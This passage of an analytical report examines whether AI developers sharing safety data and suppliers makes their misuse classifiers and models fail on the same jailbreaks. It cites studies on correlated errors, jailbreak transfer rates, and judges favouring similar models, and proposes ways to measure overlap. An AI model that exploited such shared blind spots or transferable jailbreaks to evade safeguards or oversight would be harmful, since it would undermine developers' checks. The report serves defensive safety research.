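| Neither | 0.779 |

Sharing pretraining data thus raised the correlation by only 0.03, while sharing the pretraining run raised it by another 0.17. The data affected how often jailbreaks worked more than which prompts worked. The models had only 1 billion parameters. They also all had the same safety data in this comparison, so it doesn't measure how much exchanging safety cases would raise the correlation. That shared safety training may be one reason even unrelated models had a correlation of 0.779. Another is that some jailbreaks are stronger than others.

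These results suggest that the choice of base model matters a great deal for A and B. If both companies built their misuse classifiers from the same open model, the classifiers could have very similar weaknesses. Their weaknesses would probably be more independent if the companies swapped cases but built on separately pretrained models.

### Similar methods and higher ability

Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes even without the companies formally sharing data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined answers to multiple-choice questions from 349 models on Hugging Face's public leaderboard and 71 on Stanford's, called Helm. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 60% of the time on Helm. If they had picked randomly among the wrong answers,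 they would have matched about 13% and 33% of the time.

The researchers then estimated how these rates varied with what the two models had in common. The last row of the table is the sum of their estimates for a pair of models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average.

| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same architecture | +7.6 points | Not available |
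| Both models more accurate | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

More accurate models therefore agreed more on their mistakes, even if they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models with a different measure, called CAPA:

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

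CAPA measures how similar two models are, using the probability each gives to every answer and adjusting for how often accurate models agree just by being right. Goel and colleagues compared models only with others of similar accuracy from different developers. Models in the more capable groups were more alike, and harder questions seemed to explain little of this trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, which suggests that similar training methods contribute.

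Neither study could separate shared data from shared methods, because developers of proprietary models rarely disclose either. Other work hints at where the similarity arises. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, found that fine-tuning examples could amplify a tendency towards similar answers but didn't create it, so they think it begins in pretraining. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) followed two families of open models through later training and found that their answers became more similar in meaning during preference training. But similar answers don't always mean similar failures, because two models that refuse a request in the same words can both be right.

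Defences can also fail on the same harmful behaviours because some behaviours are easier to draw out of a model than others. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested several defences around the same model and found that this difference, measured on the undefended model, accounted for 71% of the association between the defences' failures. Keeping datasets separate wouldn't remove that part of the overlap.

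The trend towards more similar mistakes may not hold for every task. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), programs written by different models failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict, but stronger models' failures were more distinct than weaker models'. Safety failures also seem to vary more between models than exam answers do. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) sent 6,000 prompts to seven models. At least one model gave a harmful answer to 509 of them, but all seven did so for only 18. Another 43 drew harmful answers from all three of Google's Gemma models and no others. If the same number of failures had been spread at random, about 1,400 prompts would have drawn a harmful answer from at least one model, and almost certainly none would have drawn one from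 all seven. The failures did cluster, but the models still had a good deal of independence that shared data could reduce.

Similarity also weakens automated checking. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others, and every judge favoured models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. In a separate experiment, a model learned more from another model's labels when the two had made different mistakes beforehand. This fits the case for exchanging data between developers whose models differ, but it also suggests that later exchanges will be less useful if earlier ones have made the models more alike.

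### Suppliers that several developers use

Developers already hire some of the same contractors for data work. Fortune (2025) named Google, Meta and OpenAI as customers of the data-labelling company Scale AI. A contractor may give each customer different cases but use the same annotators, instructions or quality checks for all of them, which could produce similar errors in datasets that have no cases in common.

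Developers have reacted strongly to changes at these suppliers, though apparently for other reasons. In June 2025, Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI and hired its chief executive. *Google may cut ties with Scale AI after Meta's $14.3B stake* (Çelebi, 2025) cites a Reuters report that Google had planned to pay Scale $200 million that year but was preparing to leave. OpenAI also ended its work with Scale, although Storyboard18 reports that it had begun to withdraw before the deal. The concern was that Meta might learn about its rivals' plans.

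Mercor, which hires doctors, lawyers and other specialists to help train models, has worked for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. After Mercor confirmed a security breach, Meta paused all its work with the company and other developers reconsidered theirs, according to Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor*. But by July 2026 Mercor was in talks for a valuation of $20 billion, twice its previous one (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*). The breach therefore doesn't seem to have ended demand for suppliers that several developers share.

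Developers also share testers. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes incidents at all three companies that reportedly involved one vendor. A fault in such a vendor's methods, or a kind of test it overlooks, can affect several developers at once.

These cases show that developers watch their suppliers for leaks and conflicts of interest, but none proves that a common supplier caused models to fail in the same ways. Watching for leaks and conflicts doesn't require anyone to compare the errors in different customers' data. A developer could ask its supplier to assign it separate annotators, or at least to tell an independent auditor how much its annotation team overlaps with those of other customers.

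### What common coverage is worth

For dangers that developers already know about, pooling data can be worth the loss of independence. If two independent models each miss 10% of requests that use a known attack, 1% of those requests get past both. If pooled cases reduce each model's miss rate to 1%, at most 1% get past both, however similar the models have become.

Pooling also protects against an attacker who tries the same request on several companies' models and needs only one to comply. In the earlier example, this attacker has a 19% chance of succeeding against two independent models with 10% miss rates. After the swap, the chance is 8.8% if the correlation is 0.5, and lower if the correlation is higher.

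In Chang and colleagues' tests on small models, a prompt that worked at least 90% of the time on one model had a 59% chance of working that reliably on a model with different pretraining data. So B's jailbreaks would often be useful to A, though A should try them on its own model first.

The loss of independence matters more for dangers that the pool doesn't cover. Pooled cases may do little to reduce miss rates for those dangers, but may still make the models more alike. A pool that helps every developer defend against the same attacks could leave them all with the same weakness against a new one.

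### Keeping some data and tests separate

Developers can share some cases of known dangers and keep others private. Developer B might give developer A its older jailbreaks but reserve some of its data for one classifier that never trains on pooled cases. That classifier might be less accurate than the others, but it would be more likely to reveal a failure that the pool had caused in them. Private tests serve a similar purpose if developers don't all base them on the pool's list of dangers. However, A doesn't get the reserved cases, some of which it may badly need.

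Another option is for companies to exchange descriptions of gaps, as in a flaw report, and each write their own cases. Two companies would then cover the same situation with different examples and independent labels. The cases may still be alike if both companies use similar models to write them. Variety on the surface isn't enough to prevent shared blind spots. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), different coding agents wrote the same program in three languages, and many of the versions failed on exactly the same inputs.

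Neither method fills a gap that all developers share. Someone has to find the gap by looking outside their datasets, perhaps by asking speakers of a neglected language what goes wrong, and then commission new cases. A small batch may not be enough. *Answering in the User's Variety* added examples that taught a model to match the user's dialect or spelling. The model also matched features missing from those examples, but only at the largest amount tested, when 60,000 added pairs made up a third of the training data.

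If A and B commission data together, they can still train their models on different cases. Suppose they need Latvian data and order 1,000 cases from each of two unrelated suppliers. A trains on one batch and B on the other, as in the experiment by Bommasani and colleagues that trained models on separate samples. They lose the saving from sharing, because each company pays for as many cases as it would alone, but one supplier's mistakes are less likely to affect both models. They could also hold back some cases from each batch to test the other company's model.

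A could go further by training several versions of its model and, among those that are equally safe, releasing the one whose misses overlap least with B's. B would have to report its misses on a common set of prompts. This approach could work because many equally accurate models can disagree about individual cases, which researchers call the Rashomon effect. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) studies how far learning methods can limit the errors that accurate models share.

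### Measuring overlap before and after an exchange

Developers can check whether sharing data has made their models fail on more of the same prompts. They need a set of dangerous prompts that neither company has trained on, including some of a kind that the shared data doesn't cover. They run both models on this set before and after the exchange, and record which prompts each one misses.

Suppose that before the exchange, each model misses 300 of 3,000 prompts, and 90 of these misses (3% of all prompts) are shared. The correlation between the two models' misses is about 0.22. After the exchange, each model misses only 180 prompts, but 96 of these misses (3.2% of all prompts) are shared, and the correlation has risen to about 0.5. Each model has improved a great deal, but using one to check the other works no better than before.

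More capable models may make more similar mistakes even without shared data, so A should also test a version trained on extra data of its own, as in the small trial described earlier. If that version's misses overlap with B's just as much, the shared data probably didn't cause the increase. The test set also has to be large, because there are few prompts that both models miss. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2% in the share of prompts both miss, the developers would need about 2,300 prompts for each measurement, or somewhat fewer if they use the same prompts each time.

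Developers should agree in advance on how to measure shared blind spots. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that models can seem much more or less alike depending on what counts as independence and which models and questions are compared. For example, a measure that accounts for all models doing worse on hard questions will attribute less of the overlap to monoculture. Measuring the share of prompts that two models both miss requires no assumption about independence, but the result still depends on which prompts are used.

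Before testing for failures, developers could also look for partners whose models are likely to fail differently from their own. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts using ordinary compression software, since texts that share many patterns take up less space when compressed together. After adjusting for how often each character occurred, the paper found that pairs of models with fewer shared patterns also made fewer of the same mistakes on ten unrelated tests. Average agreement in mistakes, where 0 means no more than chance, fell from 0.167 for the most similar fifth of pairs to 0.086 for the least similar fifth. The relationship was weak for individual pairs, so this method could help a developer choose which others to approach but couldn't replace a test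 on dangerous prompts.
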